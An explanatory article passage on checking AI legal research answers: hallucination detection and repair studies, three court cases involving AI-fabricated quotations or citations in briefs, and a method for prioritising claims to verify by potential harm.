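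| Currency | Look for later versions or negative treatment | Whether the change affects this point |
| Jurisdiction and status | Compare the court, date and type of document | Whether the rule fits the facts or an exception applies |
| Support | Flag claims that look doubtful | Whether the passage establishes the claim |

Links to sources make an answer faster to check, but the reader still has to read the sources. Thomson Reuters promotes a rebuilt version of its assistant CoCounsel partly on the grounds that lawyers can trace every citation to a linked source. The law firm Steptoe welcomes the design but points out that a link shows only that the source exists.

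### Automatic detection and repair

Other software tries to judge whether the source text supports an answer. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tests this on RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers in which people marked the unsupported words. The detector, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, read 2,700 answers alongside their source text and flagged 916. People had marked errors in 740 of these, a precision of 80.8%. The detector missed another 203 faulty answers, so it found 78.5% of all the faulty ones. These results come from the best of five training runs, one of which failed to produce a usable detector.

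The researchers then split the flagged answers into individual claims and had a larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, judge whether the source supported each one. They could match 6,921 claims to the human marks. The model flagged 2,584 of these, including 1,035 (86%) of the 1,206 that people had marked, but 60% of its flags were on claims that people had not marked.

Those flags could still save a reader time. In these answers, someone who read only the flagged claims would read 37% of all claims and find 86% of the marked errors. A looser setting flagged 3,315 claims, which included 91% of the marked errors. The additional 731 claims contained only 63 more errors, or about one in every 12 claims.

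Mulakkayala and colleagues also compared three automatic ways to repair unsupported claims: deleting them, replacing them with source text, or rewriting them. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the software could delete the claim instead. Three AI judges then checked the results for hallucinations.

| Repair | Claims kept | Hallucinated, Qwen judge | Hallucinated, Llama judge | Hallucinated, Gemma judge |
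|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but their estimates of the benefit of deletion ranged from 4 to 39 percentage points. The judges were also much stricter than the people. Before any repair, they found hallucinations in 74% to 98% of the 176 flagged answers that people had marked clean. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the percentages, though deletion may have ranked first partly because it left less text to criticise.

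Repair can also remove correct information. One claim was that a woman had been arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the source supported only the 15 years. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it kept the correct one. In another answer, the software replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence about its menu. The repairs changed 83.5% of the answers that people had marked clean, and the study can't show whether those edits fixed missed errors or damaged good answers.

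Deleting an exception can turn a correct legal rule into a false one. Flagging doubtful claims for the reader is therefore safer than editing them automatically, at least with a checker this imprecise.

Detectors that need less computation measure how closely an answer resembles the retrieved text. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) tested one on RAGTruth answers from six models. The detector links each sentence of an answer to passages with similar vectors and gives higher scores to answers with more links. Supported answers scored slightly higher than hallucinated ones for the three Llama 2 models, as intended, but hallucinated answers scored higher for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B.

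Shen suggests that these models' false statements closely follow the wording of the passages. One GPT-4 answer about cleaning under a laptop keyboard received the highest possible score even though it included an unsupported step.

The evidence for a reversal is weak. GPT-4 hallucinated so rarely that its test set probably contained only about six hallucinated answers. The reversal also disappeared for all three models when Shen required a closer match before linking two texts. But even if there is no reversal, the detector would be a poor safeguard, because it was barely better than chance across all six models. A developer should test any detector on answers from the model in use and repeat the test after changing models.

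### An answer faithful to the wrong document

Even a perfect detector of unsupported claims would miss many of the errors that retrieval introduces. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that traces how much each part of an answer depends on the retrieved text. It looks for answers that are inconsistent with that text, so it can miss an answer that accurately repeats the wrong text.

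Suppose a search returns only the 30-day appeal rule and the model answers "30 days". The text fully supports this answer, which is right if the opponent was a private company but wrong if it was a federal agency, because the limit is then 60 days. A detector that compares only the answer and the text must give the same score in both cases. Adding the question to the comparison helps only if the detector has the 60-day rule from another source, because the retrieved text doesn't include it.

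Automatic repair could make this worse by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. If the model had learned the exception in training and correctly answered "60 days", the checker would find no support for that answer in the text. The repair step could then change it to the 30-day rule.

*A Short Survey of Viewing Large Language Models in Legal Aspect* (2023) treats a source's support for an answer as necessary but not sufficient. A system also needs to test whether the source applies, by checking its labels and then searching again for exceptions and later changes. The second search matters most in the appeal example, because the 30-day rule would pass every label check.

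### Legal research products in court

A database cited by Hicks lists more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving material fabricated by AI. In three US cases from 2025 and 2026, the lawyers had used products made for legal research.

In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer used Westlaw's CoCounsel to draft two briefs in a criminal appeal. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". Every authority they questioned was real, but three quotations did not appear in the cited sources. The briefs also misrepresented two earlier decisions, describing one as reversing a longer sentence for a defendant's role in a crime when the court had upheld it.

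The lawyer had a staff member upload trial court documents to create the first draft, then worked on it for six hours without catching these errors. The court removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. His client had to wait for another lawyer to write new briefs.

The lawyer conceded that AI had produced the false quotations, but the court did not investigate how, so it is unknown whether CoCounsel had retrieved the two decisions or whether its model would have made the same mistakes without documents. The case shows that a legal research product can produce these errors, but not that retrieval introduced them. The judges warned lawyers to understand a tool's risks "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", and cited the Stanford study.

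According to LLRX, the lawyer appears to have used CoCounsel after August 2025. The errors therefore came from a newer product than the ones in the Stanford test, although one case doesn't show how often such errors occur.

In the second case, two lawyers filed a motion in a trademark dispute in Pennsylvania. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. ibspot.com Inc*, Kearney (2026) identified eight instances in which the cited authorities did not support the claims, came from irrelevant jurisdictions or were misquoted. The lead lawyer swore that a new law clerk had used Lexis+ AI and LexisNexis's Protégé as the main research tools. In recounting the facts, Judge Kearney relied on that statement and did not trace the individual errors to either product, so the clerk or another tool may have caused some of them.

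The lead lawyer asked the clerk to double-check the citations but did not check them herself. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that she had to pay $4,000 to a non-profit legal service provider. The article calls the errors "hallucinated case citations", which could suggest invented cases, but the judge listed misused authorities and inaccurate quotations.

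The third case, *Lacey v. State Farm*, did involve invented cases. *Sanctions for Undisclosed AI Use Underscore Risks of Generative Tools in Litigation* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that 9 of the 27 citations in a ten-page brief were flawed, including at least two to cases that did not exist. The special master, a former judge handling part of the case, pointed out two errors, but the revised brief still contained others. According to Legal Newsline, he ordered two law firms to pay $31,100.

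The ABA Journal reports that the lawyer who prepared the outline said it relied partly on AI in CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. Gemini is a general chatbot, so the invented cases may not have come from a legal product.

Different checks would have caught different errors. A citation lookup should have flagged the invented cases in *Lacey* but would have passed the authorities the judges questioned in *Farris*. Checking the quotations against their sources would have caught the three false ones in *Farris*, but someone had to read the two earlier decisions to discover that the brief misrepresented them.

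### Ranking claims by potential harm

Checking takes time. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that labelling a test question takes 10 to 20 minutes when the subject and sources are narrow, plus 20 to 40 minutes of legal review if the question is difficult. A lawyer checking one answer does similar reading but doesn't have to fill in every label.

One of the systems Das and colleagues tested made about 18 claims per answer. At an assumed three minutes per claim, checking them all would take about 54 minutes. If the tool saved an hour of research, only six minutes of that saving would remain. Users can reduce the checking by asking for shorter answers and deleting claims they don't need.

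Users who can't check everything immediately should start where an error would do the most damage. Taranukhin and Shwartz put deadlines, eligibility, the choice of court, housing loss, immigration status and irreversible steps in the highest group. Claims that affect planning or the preparation of documents come next, followed by background. One way to turn this into an order is

priority = chance of error × harm / minutes needed to check

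The next table applies this to three invented claims, with harm on a scale from 1 to 100.

| Claim | Chance of error | Harm | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for an appeal | 5% | 100 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Holding of the main case | 15% | 30 | 10 | 0.45 |
| Year of a case mentioned as background | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The deadline comes first even though it is the least likely to be wrong. The numbers are guesses, but fairly large changes to them would not alter the order. Developers can use similar weights to compare systems by dividing the total weight of the unsupported claims by the total weight of all claims. If only the deadline in this example is wrong, the ordinary error rate is 33% but the weighted rate is 76% (100 / 131).

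Ranking is enough for an early research note if the writer marks the remaining claims as unchecked. For a court filing, it is useful only for choosing what to read first, because the Sixth Circuit expects lawyers to examine every citation they submit. Kearney held that a lawyer who signs a filing can't leave this duty to a subordinate or another lawyer.

Many people who use public legal chatbots can't do these checks themselves. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite a 2022 Legal Services Corporation study, which found that low-income Americans received no help or too little for 92% of their civil legal problems. For these users, the system should withhold high-risk claims, such as a filing deadline, until it has the facts it needs. It can still provide lower-risk information, such as how tenants usually request repairs.
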